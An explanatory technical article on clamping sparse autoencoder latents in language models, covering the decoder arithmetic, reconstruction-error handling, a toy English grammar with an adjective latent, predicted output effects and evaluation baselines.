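# Clamping sparse autoencoder features: effects on language model output and grammaticality

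## Sparse autoencoders and how a latent is clamped

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity. It rewrites each of the model's activation vectors as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a latent. Some latents track things a person can name, such as Arabic script or mentions of a famous bridge, and these latents are called features. In a clamping experiment, researchers fix a latent's value while the model generates text and check whether the text changes.

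In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a tiny model of simplified English and found a latent that is active only on adjectives. Does changing that latent change what the model writes?

The adjective latent might not affect what the model writes. An SAE learns from the model's activations alone and gets no information about how the model goes on to use them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that its latents could therefore reflect structure in the training text and have no bearing on how the network works. Testing whether the adjective latent affects the output requires changing the latent's value and checking whether the output changes.

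### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe this process formally in *Steering LLMs?* for readers new to language models.

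Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers called blocks. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, and each block computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Within a block, an attention module brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

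Information only flows forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of the word "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model computes the same vector for "bar" in both sentences, because the words that settle its meaning come later. Clamping a latent at one token can therefore affect the predictions at that position and later ones, but never at earlier ones.

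Menon and colleagues trained a very small transformer on English, with two blocks and 128 numbers per token. The grammar they used has six parts of speech with ten words each. Without intervention, more than 99% of the sentences the model writes follow the grammar. The SAE sits between the two blocks, so the second block processes whatever the experimenter changes.

### The encoder, the decoder and sparsity

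Write $x$ for the activation vector at one token. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the latents $z$ from $x$, and the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ matrices and the $b$ vectors are learned. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so no latent can come out of the encoder below zero. The second equation is easier to read as a sum. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then

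$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each latent contributes its own fixed vector $d_i$, its decoder direction, scaled by the latent's current value. A latent at zero contributes nothing.

An SAE usually has many more latents than $x$ has numbers. Menon and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight times as many. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) has about 34 million latents and was trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time. Fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

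Nothing in the reconstruction task itself makes the latents sparse, so the training procedure has to force the issue. The older method adds an L1 penalty, a charge on the summed size of the latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. This loss is still standard, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives it in the same form. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the loss can be lowered just by rescaling. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) prevents this by scaling each decoder direction to length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each latent's penalty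 by the length of its decoder direction. Neither fix prevents what Templeton and colleagues call shrinkage, in which the penalty makes the values of latents that should be active systematically too low.

The other main method is top-k. After the ReLU, the SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) keeps 32 of 24,576 latents. The adjective latent comes from a much less sparse SAE, with 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, so up to one latent in eight can be active at once. The activation vector also has 128 numbers. Menon and colleagues nonetheless found top-k SAEs more interpretable than L1 ones on their languages.

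Jørgensen and Hansen use a third kind of SAE, from a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the encoder outputs zero for any value below it. The decoder, which is the part that matters for the arithmetic of a clamp, has the same form in all of these designs.

### What a clamp does to the activation

To clamp latent $i$ at a value $c$, the experimenter runs the model up to the SAE's layer, encodes the activation, overwrites $z_i$ with $c$, decodes, and continues the forward pass from the decoded activation. The overwrite happens after encoding, so the other latents keep their values. In a top-k SAE, this means that clamping one latent never removes another from the top k.

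Call the new reconstruction $\hat{x}'$. Subtracting the old one gives

$$\hat{x}' - \hat{x} = \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + c\,d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j d_j\Big) - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + z_i\,d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j d_j\Big) = (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

The bias and all the other latents cancel, so a clamp moves the reconstruction along one fixed line. The distance depends on how far the latent was from $c$.

However, $\hat{x}$ is only an approximation of $x$. The leftover $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, and experimenters differ in what they do with it. Menon and colleagues drop it. They pass on the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, which they call a reconstructed run. Templeton and colleagues keep the error and add it back after the clamp, as do O'Brien and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen. The second block, or whatever follows the SAE, therefore receives one of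 two vectors:

$$\text{reconstruction alone:}\quad x - e + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

$$\text{error added back:}\quad x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

When the error $e$ is added back, clamping a latent at its existing value leaves the model unchanged, so any change in the output comes from changing the latent. If only the reconstruction is used, the model loses $e$ even before the latent is clamped, and that loss can be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing.

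Menon and colleagues measured how reconstruction alone affected output in their own setting by generating text from unclamped reconstructions. For top-k SAEs without normalisation, an average of 92.46% of the English output was still valid. With normalised inputs and decoder directions and an extra learned bias, the figure fell to 50.12%. For L1 SAEs without normalisation, it was 0.29%. The researchers limited their search for features to SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy. Even so, the fair comparison for a clamped run in this type of experiment is a reconstructed run without a clamp, because comparing the clamped run with the original model would attribute the SAE's own errors to the latent.

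Even with the error added back, changing the activation along $d_i$ usually also changes it along the directions of other latents, because decoder directions cannot all be orthogonal when they outnumber the dimensions. The clamped latent is the only one that changes in the list passed to the decoder, but encoding the new activation again could give different values for several others.

Clamping is easy to confuse with additive steering, which adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the activation:

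$$\text{additive steering:}\quad x + \alpha\, d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the same at every token, regardless of the latent's activation. If $d$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ and the latent is at zero, then clamping to $c$ with the error added back is the same as additive steering with $\alpha = c$. A sparse latent is zero on most tokens, so the two methods often agree. They differ only where the latent is already active. A clamp can lower a latent that is above $c$, while adding a positive multiple of $d_i$ never does.

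The direction in additive steering need not come from an SAE. Templeton and colleagues built some directions by averaging the model's activations on a few positive examples and subtracting the average on negative ones. They tested these example-based vectors on seven cases where clamping a feature had worked. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and did not usefully steer the model in the other five. This is weak evidence that SAE directions are better, because clamping had already succeeded in all seven cases and the example-based vectors came from very few examples. Templeton and colleagues say that the other methods may do as well or better with more data.

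A related method multiplies latents instead of fixing them. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of image models, scales all active latents by a factor $\gamma$, decodes the result, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction to get the steering vector. The bias cancels, so each active latent contributes $(\gamma - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$. This can strengthen whatever the SAE already detects in an image, but it cannot switch on a latent that is at zero, which is the aim of most clamping experiments on text.

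### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example with made-up numbers, an activation has two entries and an SAE has three latents, whose decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The third latent is the adjective latent. The decoder bias is zero and the clamp value is $c = 5$.

Suppose the activation at a noun is $x = (2.0, 1.0)$ and the encoder returns latents $(1.8, 0.9, 0)$. The reconstruction is $(1.8, 0.9)$ and the error is $(0.2, 0.1)$. The adjective latent is 0, so clamping it to 5 shifts the vector by $(5 - 0) \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$.

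At an adjective, let $x = (3.6, 4.2)$ and the latents be $(0.5, 0, 5)$. The reconstruction is $(3.5, 4.0)$ and the error is $(0.1, 0.2)$. The third latent already equals the clamp value, so the shift is $(5 - 5) \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which is zero.

| What the next block receives | At the noun (latent at 0) | At the adjective (latent at 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (2.0, 1.0) | (3.6, 4.2) |
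| Clamp to 5, reconstruction alone | (4.8, 4.9) | (3.5, 4.0) |
| Clamp to 5, error added back | (5.0, 5.0) | (3.6, 4.2) |
| Additive steering, α = 5 | (5.0, 5.0) | (6.6, 8.2) |

At the noun, the clamp with the error added back and additive steering give the same vector. At the adjective, this clamp changes nothing, while additive steering moves the activation to where it would be if the latent were 10. The reconstruction-only clamp also changes the adjective's activation, even though the latent's value stays the same, and the change is entirely SAE error.

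Clamping the latent to zero leaves the noun's vector unchanged, because the latent was already zero there, and subtracts $(3, 4)$ from the adjective's vector.

### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Two demonstrations by researchers at Anthropic made clamping well known. In the earlier one, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. They attached the SAE to the activations inside the MLP rather than to the residual stream, but a clamp is computed the same way in both places.

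They first set the latent to zero on Arabic passages, which made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens that followed. Then they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a prompt with an obvious continuation and no Arabic, and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The samples changed as expected if the latent represents Arabic script. Because the clamp was set to one times the observed maximum, the latent never went above a value it reaches on real text.

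A one-layer model makes such a test easier because no layers follow the MLP. A latent's effect on the output scores is therefore close to linear, and Bricken and colleagues could largely work it out from the weights before clamping anything. It was unclear whether clamping would work in a large model until Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of their features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. Clamping it to ten times its maximum activation led the model to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

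These results show that some latents influence the output, and that a label based only on where a latent is active can correctly predict the influence. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked their examples for ease of analysis, and Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward interpretations.

### The choices behind a clamping experiment

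**Clamp value.** The raw value of a latent means little by itself, because its scale depends on how the SAE was trained. A natural unit is $v_{\max}$, the largest absolute value that the latent reaches on a sample of ordinary text. Menon and colleagues take it from 1,280 sequences and divide the range from $-v_{\max}$ to $v_{\max}$ into ten equal intervals, which gives eleven clamp values:

$$v_j = -v_{\max} + \frac{j}{10} \cdot 2v_{\max}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, 10$$

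The grid runs from $-v_{\max}$ to $v_{\max}$ in steps of $0.2\,v_{\max}$. Menon and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues as the precedent for scaling by the maximum. Templeton and colleagues typically try values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and they report that interesting results usually require going outside the observed range. At around 100 times the maximum, the text degenerates into nonsense. The formal-language grid of Menon and colleagues stops at the maximum itself, a tenth of the Golden Gate setting. They found that clamping the adjective latent had no visible effect. Larger values might have had one, although there is no particular reason why a two-block model should need the same multiples as Claude.

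Some papers give raw values instead, so their numbers are not comparable. O'Brien and colleagues clamp a latent in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to 10 and 12, having noticed that text mostly began to change above 10. Their 10 is the value of the latent itself, whereas the Golden Gate feature's 10 is a multiple of its maximum. Jørgensen and Hansen try values from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2 9B and pick the best one for each feature, since they do not expect every feature to need the same strength.

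Clamping a latent to zero, the middle value of the grid, ablates it. This removes the latent's contribution on tokens where it was active and leaves all other tokens unchanged. The decoder never received values like the five below zero during training, because a ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers. The formula still works, and the clamp adds a negative multiple of $d_i$. On a token where the latent was at its maximum, clamping it to $-v_{\max}$ moves the activation by twice that maximum in the reverse direction.

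Menon and colleagues include negative clamp values in case the latent's effect is the opposite of what its explanation suggests. Negative clamps can produce meaningful behaviour, at least in large models. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet to a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they clamped it far below zero on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

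The layer where the SAE is placed determines how much of the model's computation can still respond to the clamp. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract features. O'Brien and colleagues chose the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini because their SAE reached a far lower training loss there than at other layers. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, then tried layer 17 as a check. Results from one layer may not hold at others, since a latent that does nothing at one layer might have a counterpart that matters at another.

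Researchers usually clamp a latent at every token, including those in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamp it at the start-of-sequence token, which is the entire prompt in Menon and colleagues' free-generation experiments. An adjective latent held at $v_{\max}$ is then as high on verbs, conjunctions and nouns as on adjectives, which never happened in training. If the clamp changes one word, that word becomes part of the input for every later word, and attention can also pick up the shifted activations from all earlier positions. The finished text therefore reflects these accumulated effects as well as the latent's direct effect on the next word.

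A concept often has more than one latent. Bricken and colleagues found several for Arabic script, including one that fires on the prefix "al-" where the main one does not. Larger SAEs tend to have more latents per concept. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE of Templeton and colleagues corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest. They suspect that such high clamp values are needed partly because a latent is usually active together with several related ones on real text, while the experimenter changes only one.

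An experimenter can also clamp a set of latents instead of just one. In some of their later experiments, Menon and colleagues fix up to 15 adjective latents at the same value, and the shift becomes the sum of $(c - z_i)\,d_i$ over the set. For 15 silent latents with unit-length directions at right angles to each other, the total shift is $\sqrt{15}$, or nearly four, times as long as for one latent. If the directions all point the same way, it is 15 times as long. A set that works where a single latent failed may therefore succeed partly because the shift is larger. To separate the effect of size from the effect of using more latents, one would have to compare the set with a single latent clamped at a proportionally higher value.

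## Choosing a part-of-speech latent and predicting its effect

Before clamping the adjective latent, an experimenter has to check that it tracks adjectives and predict how the text should change if the latent affects the model's output. Both are hard in English, but Menon and colleagues made them much easier by training their model on an invented language.

### A small English grammar

The language comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a study of SAE designs that reuses this grammar, describes how it generates sentences. A program starts with a placeholder for the whole sentence. It then repeatedly picks any placeholder in the string, draws one of that placeholder's rules at random, and replaces the placeholder with the right-hand side of the rule, until only words are left.

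The rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{S} &\to \text{NP VP} \\
\text{NP} &\to \text{Pro} \mid \text{N} \mid \text{NP Conj NP} \mid \text{Adj N} \\
\text{VP} &\to \text{V} \mid \text{V NP} \mid \text{VP Conj VP} \mid \text{VP Adv}
\end{aligned}
$$

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. Vertical bars separate alternatives. The other symbols stand for the six parts of speech: pronouns, nouns, conjunctions, adjectives, verbs and adverbs.

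For example, S can become NP VP, then Adj N VP, then Adj N V NP, and finally Adj N V Pro. With English words filled in, that could be "old dogs chase them". Some rules contain the symbol they rewrite, so phrases can nest and sentences can get long. The grammar has no agreement, verb endings or relative clauses, and a noun takes at most one adjective.

Menon and colleagues trained their two-block transformer for 70,000 steps on sentences sampled from this grammar on the fly, so it had no fixed corpus to memorise. Its sentences are almost always grammatical, even with each word drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

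With a formal grammar, the experimenter knows every word's category and can count adjectives in the output without a part-of-speech tagger, which might make mistakes. The grammar also defines exactly which sentences are legal, so a standard parsing algorithm can check any string. English is harder to score because many words change category with context and people disagree about which sentences are acceptable. However, a result from a grammar with sixty words and a handful of rules may not carry over to a large model.

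### Matching a latent to a part of speech

Menon and colleagues looked for latents by hand. They started with the variables a program would need to generate each language, which for English are the parts of speech. For each latent, they looked at words that activated it and words that did not, then wrote down a hypothesis such as "adjectives". They scored the hypothesis by computing the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and what the hypothesis predicts. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

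Researchers more commonly have a large language model write the explanations, but Menon and colleagues avoided this because the model might not be familiar with their grammars. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that generating explanations also adds prompt choices and settings that probably affect the final scores. Manual inspection has a weakness too, because people who expect to find parts of speech will look for them. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that each language could have several equivalent descriptions and that they chose the ones they found most intuitive.

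Menon and colleagues also labeled the latent without considering its effect on the output, because they wanted to evaluate explanations that rest on correlation alone. Some researchers instead ablate a latent and look at what happens before deciding what it represents. Because Menon and colleagues didn't use that kind of evidence, the later clamp is a real test of their label.

The correlations were high:

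| Explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | 0.999 |
| Adjectives | 0.985 |
| Verbs | 0.964 |
| Conjunctions | 0.932 |

All four come from top-k SAEs with 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, without normalisation or an extra input bias. Menon and colleagues write that their top-k SAEs contain features for every part of speech, but they give no correlation for nouns or pronouns.

A correlation below 1 doesn't have to mean that the latent fires on the wrong words. The adjective latent is active only on adjectives, but its strength varies from one adjective to the next. Score the hypothesis as 1 on adjectives and 0 elsewhere. If a share $p$ of all words are adjectives, and the latent has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ on them and is zero on everything else, then

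$$r^2 = \frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{(1-p)\,m^2 + s^2}$$

If one word in ten is an adjective, a perfectly selective adjective latent with a correlation of 0.985 has activations on adjectives with a standard deviation of about 17% of their mean. If conjunctions are equally frequent, a conjunction latent with a correlation of 0.932 could also be perfectly selective, with a standard deviation of about 37% of the mean.

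*Projecting Assumptions* scores latents with F1, which ignores activation strength. The score combines the share of a latent's active tokens that belong to a category with the share of the category's tokens on which the latent is active. The model in that study is also a two-block transformer trained on the English grammar, and the SAEs have 256 latents. The model's activations form visible clusters by part of speech, which an SAE could find, but whether a single latent isolates one category depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs and SAEs with a learned threshold per latent had lower F1 scores than SpaDE, a new design the study proposes, whose most selective latents scored perfectly. The lower scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The adjective latent is therefore partly a product of the SAE that Menon and colleagues chose.

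### Parts of speech in a large model

A single latent rarely matches a single category this cleanly in natural text. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of speech in Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, using a public SAE with 131,072 latents and about 250,000 English tokens labeled with 17 part-of-speech tags. For each tag, they trained a linear classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by how strongly they indicated that tag. They then selected latents from the top of the list until 95% of the tag's words activated at least one of them.

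The tags used 498 latents in total, and 12% of these were used for more than one tag. The groups of latents for each tag were not very selective. For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues divided the rate at which its own group fired on it by the sum of the rates at which all the groups fired on it. This ratio would be 1 if no other group fired on the tag and about 0.06 if all groups fired on it equally often, and it averaged 0.27. Adjectives overlapped with nouns, adverbs and proper nouns.

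*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reported a similar problem with latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Single part-of-speech categories did not predict their firing well, so the study merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words".

An experimenter who wanted to clamp "the adjective latent" in Llama would therefore probably have to choose a set of latents, some of which also respond to words other than adjectives. Bondielli and colleagues ran no interventions, so they did not test whether clamping such a set changes the text, and they warn against treating their classifier weights as causal evidence.

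They checked whether their classifiers had memorised words. When they gave every word form a random tag, the classifier still reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real tags. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role, although 54% seems high for labels with no grammatical content. The question can't arise in the toy grammar, where the adjectives are ten fixed words, so a latent for adjectives is the same as a latent for those ten words. This doesn't affect the predictions, because the same rules apply to all ten.

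### What may follow each part of speech

The adjective latent is active once the model has read an adjective, when its only task is to predict the next word. If the second block uses the latent, clamping it high should make the model write the kinds of words that follow adjectives.

The rules determine what that is:

| Word just written | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Adjective | Noun |
| Verb | Noun, pronoun, adjective, conjunction, adverb, end of sentence |
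| Adverb | Conjunction, adverb, end of sentence |
| Noun or pronoun in the subject | Verb, conjunction |
| Noun or pronoun in the object | Conjunction, adverb, end of sentence |
| Conjunction between noun phrases | Noun, pronoun, adjective |
| Conjunction between verb phrases | Verb |

Adjectives appear in only one rule, Adj N, so a noun always follows. A verb is followed by a noun phrase if it takes an object, and otherwise by an adverb, a conjunction or the end of the sentence, so two verbs never appear side by side. An adverb always ends a verb phrase, so it can be followed by the same things as a verb without an object.

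Menon and colleagues call the next-word distribution after adjectives, verbs and adverbs static, meaning it doesn't depend on the word's position in the sentence. This is exactly right for adjectives. For verbs and adverbs, the list of legal next words is fixed, but their probabilities can change with position. If each of the four verb-phrase rules has probability 1/4, a sentence ends right after its first verb a quarter of the time. But if the model has written a verb, a conjunction and a second verb, the sentence ends there only an eighth of the time, because the joined phrase may itself be part of a longer one. The predictions for the verb and adverb latents therefore cover which words become more or less likely, not their exact probabilities.

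### The predictions

Menon and colleagues predict that if a latent's effect grows steadily with its value, clamping the latent to a high value shifts the output towards what normally follows the corresponding part of speech. They make this prediction for SAEs trained with a modified loss, but their argument depends only on the grammar, so it also applies to ordinary SAEs.

An adjective latent should raise the share of nouns rather than adjectives, because an adjective never follows another adjective in this grammar. If anything, adjectives should become rarer as nouns take their place. By contrast, strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model mention the bridge more. The effects differ because a topic, unlike a part of speech in this grammar, tends to persist from one word to the next. For large models, researchers have a separate measure, the output score,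 of how much a latent promotes the words its decoder direction points to.

Clamping a verb latent should lower the share of verbs. This prediction is less specific than the one for adjectives because any other part of speech can follow a verb. Clamping an adverb latent should raise the shares of conjunctions and adverbs and lower those of the other parts of speech. Adverbs are the only one of the three categories that should become more common when their own latent is clamped.

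The table gives the direction of each effect but not its size. A clamp doesn't change the other latents, so at a noun the activation would contain both the usual noun signal and a strong adjective signal. We can't predict from the grammar which signal will determine the second block's output. If the clamped latent always does, the adjective signal at each noun will make the model output another noun. No rule in the grammar allows two nouns in a row, so a completely effective clamp should also make the text ungrammatical.

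The effect of clamping is harder to predict for nouns, pronouns and conjunctions. After a noun in the subject, the sentence needs a verb or a conjunction. After a noun in the object, the sentence can end or continue with an adverb, but not with a verb. The model can distinguish the two cases by whether a verb has already appeared, but it gets that information from earlier positions through attention, and a latent that marks the current word as a noun doesn't contain it. Clamping such a latent could raise the share of verbs early in a sentence and the share of adverbs later, and averaging over whole sentences would mix the two effects.

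The words before a conjunction may not determine what it joins. After "dogs chase cats and", the next word could be "birds", which extends the object, or "run", which starts a new verb phrase. But a conjunction right after a subject noun can only join noun phrases, and one right after a verb or adverb can only join verb phrases.

The rules still don't allow a noun, pronoun or adjective directly after a noun, whatever the noun's role, or a conjunction directly after another conjunction. One could therefore predict, as with verbs, that a noun latent makes nouns less likely and a conjunction latent makes conjunctions less likely. Menon and colleagues state predictions only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs.

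### Two companion languages

Menon and colleagues trained models of the same size on two other languages, where the right continuation depends on more than the last word. Dyck-2 consists of matched brackets of two types. The string "([])()" belongs to it and "([)]" does not, because each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The rules are:

$$
\text{S} \to \text{S S} \mid \text{B}_1 \mid \text{B}_2, \qquad
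\text{B}_1 \to (\,\text{S}\,) \mid (\,), \qquad
\text{B}_2 \to [\,\text{S}\,] \mid [\,]
$$

In Dyck-2, the natural variable is depth, the number of brackets still open. One latent is active at depth 11 or more, with a correlation of 0.924. But Dyck-2 is poorly suited to testing a clamp, because even without one, an average of only 49.27% of the model's output was valid in reconstructed runs with top-k SAEs and no normalisation. For the other language, Expr, the average was 99.88%.

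Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. Operands are single digits, and there are three operators each that take one, two or three arguments:

$$
\text{S} \to \text{O} \mid \text{D}, \qquad
\text{O} \to \text{U S} \mid \text{B S S} \mid \text{T S S S}
$$

D is a digit, and U, B and T are operators with one, two and three arguments. A program can detect when an expression is complete by keeping a counter of how many more expressions are needed. The counter starts at 1, and a symbol with $n$ arguments changes it by $n - 1$. In the sequence "bin 3 un 7", where "bin" takes two arguments and "un" takes one, the counter goes to 2 after "bin", drops to 1 after "3", stays at 1 after "un" and reaches 0 after "7", which completes the expression.

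Menon and colleagues found a latent that is active almost exactly when the counter is at 1, with a correlation of 0.972. It comes from an SAE with 256 latents and $k = 16$, which is smaller and sparser than the one used for the English latents. They take the latent as strong evidence that the model keeps some form of counter, because identifying these positions without a counter would require locating the end of each operator's earlier arguments. The adjective latent needs much less computation, since the current word alone determines whether it should be active.

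The prediction for this latent is how many expressions the model will write. If the model needs four more expressions to complete a sequence and the latent is clamped to $v_{\max}$, it should write one and stop. At low values it should write more than one, or perhaps none, even if exactly one is missing. Menon and colleagues also allow for the reverse pattern, because they could not be sure in advance which effect high and low values would have.

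## Measuring part-of-speech shares, grammaticality and coherence

To test the predictions, Menon and colleagues have the model generate text from a start token while they clamp the adjective latent at every position. For each of the eleven clamp values, they record the share of each part of speech in the output and the share of sentences that are grammatical.

The program has to draw each word at random, because every sentence begins from the same start token. If it always took the most probable word, it would write the same sentence every time at a given clamp value.

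### Counting words and parsing sentences

Counting parts of speech in the toy language takes only a lookup table, even for a scrambled sentence. Checking grammaticality requires a parser, a program that determines whether the grammar's rules could have produced a given string. Menon and colleagues name CKY and Earley as two standard algorithms that can parse their grammar.

CKY lists the grammar symbols that could produce each stretch of a sentence, starting with the shortest stretches. In "old dogs chase them", "old dogs" can be a noun phrase (Adj N), and so can "them". "Chase them" can then be a verb phrase (V NP), and the whole string can be a sentence (NP VP), so the parser accepts it. In "dogs old chase them", no rule joins "old" to either of its neighbours, so no sentence symbol covers the whole string and the parser rejects it. CKY joins only two neighbouring stretches at a time, so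 the programmer first has to break up three-part rules such as NP Conj NP. Earley parsing accepts and rejects the same strings without this step. It reads from left to right and keeps a list of the rules that the words so far have partly completed.

Part-of-speech shares and grammaticality can change independently, as three tiny sets of sentences show:

| Sentences | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Pronouns | Grammatical |
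|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old dogs chase cats; they sleep | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 2 of 2 |
| dogs old chase cats; sleep they | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 0 of 2 |
| old dogs chase old cats; young birds sleep | 38% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 2 of 2 |

The first two sets have the same words in a different order, so word counts alone would not distinguish them. The third set has more than twice the share of adjectives, but it would look the same as the first to an experimenter who checked only whether the sentences parse.

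Sentence length also affects both the grammaticality rate and the part-of-speech shares. One misplaced word makes a whole sentence ungrammatical. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 90% of ten-word sentences are grammatical, but only about 82% of twenty-word sentences. A clamp that lengthened sentences would therefore lower the grammaticality rate even if the model made no more mistakes per word. Long sentences also count for more in the part-of-speech shares, because the experimenter counts words over the whole output. A string of a hundred nouns counts as much as twenty-five four-word sentences. Reporting the average sentence length next to the two measures would help readers spot both problems.

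### What to compare a clamped run with

The baseline for Menon and colleagues' clamped runs is the reconstructed run without a clamp, not the untouched model. They call the percentage of valid output in such unclamped runs the reconstruction accuracy, and they averaged it over SAE sizes and sparsity settings for each combination of language, training method and normalisation:

| Language and SAE type | No normalisation | Inputs and decoder directions normalised, extra bias | Inputs normalised | Inputs and reconstructions normalised |
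|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, top-k | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |
| English, L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expr, top-k | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| Expr, L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Dyck-2, top-k | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Dyck-2, L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Clamping a latent in a typical L1 SAE for English would show nothing about that latent. Only 0.29% of sentences are grammatical before the clamp, so even a clamp that destroyed the grammar completely could barely lower that figure. The part-of-speech shares would be just as uninformative. They would describe the second block's output when its input is too distorted to use, and a latent that normally matters might have no effect under those conditions.

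An average of 92.46% leaves plenty of room for a clamp to do visible damage, but it covers many SAEs, and a single SAE could be much better or worse. The most useful number for judging a clamp is the reconstruction accuracy of the SAE that contains the latent.

For large models there is no grammar to check the output against, so researchers usually measure reconstruction on the activations themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, define the fraction of variance explained, which apart from a scaling constant is

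$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The measure treats all directions in the activation alike, although later layers may depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little of the variance. A high score doesn't guarantee that text generated from the reconstructions will be intact, so it is worth generating some to check. This check is unnecessary if the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back.

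Another useful baseline is a random direction. A large enough push in any direction will change a model's output, so a change under a clamp might have little to do with adjectives. To test this, the experimenter replaces the decoder direction with a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps the size of the shift the same:

$$\hat{x} + |c - z_i|\,\|d_i\|\,u$$

The random shift has to match the clamp's size at every token, because a clamp moves the activation further where the latent is far from $c$. The control also helps when a clamp has no effect, since the clamp may have been too weak if random shifts of the same size have no effect either. Menon and colleagues ran no random-direction control.

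Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, generated 2,400 completions from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, while steering it with 50 random directions. They used additive steering, with decoder directions scaled to length one. They chose the strength of the random directions so that the steered activation had the same length relative to the original (about 1.6 times) and the same cosine with it (0.64) as in their SAE steering.

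Steering with random directions reduced the variety of words in the text to 0.65 of its unsteered level, and a standard detector flagged 8.5% of the completions as broken. Random directions are therefore a baseline for the amount and kind of damage to expect from steering at that strength, rather than for no effect, and a latent's effect has to differ from that baseline. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with an unrelated latent at the same strength to test whether any SAE direction would have had the same effect.

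### Tagging parts of speech in natural text

Labelling parts of speech in ordinary English requires a tagger instead of a lookup table. A tagger is a program that learns from hand-labelled text to label each word based on the word and its context.

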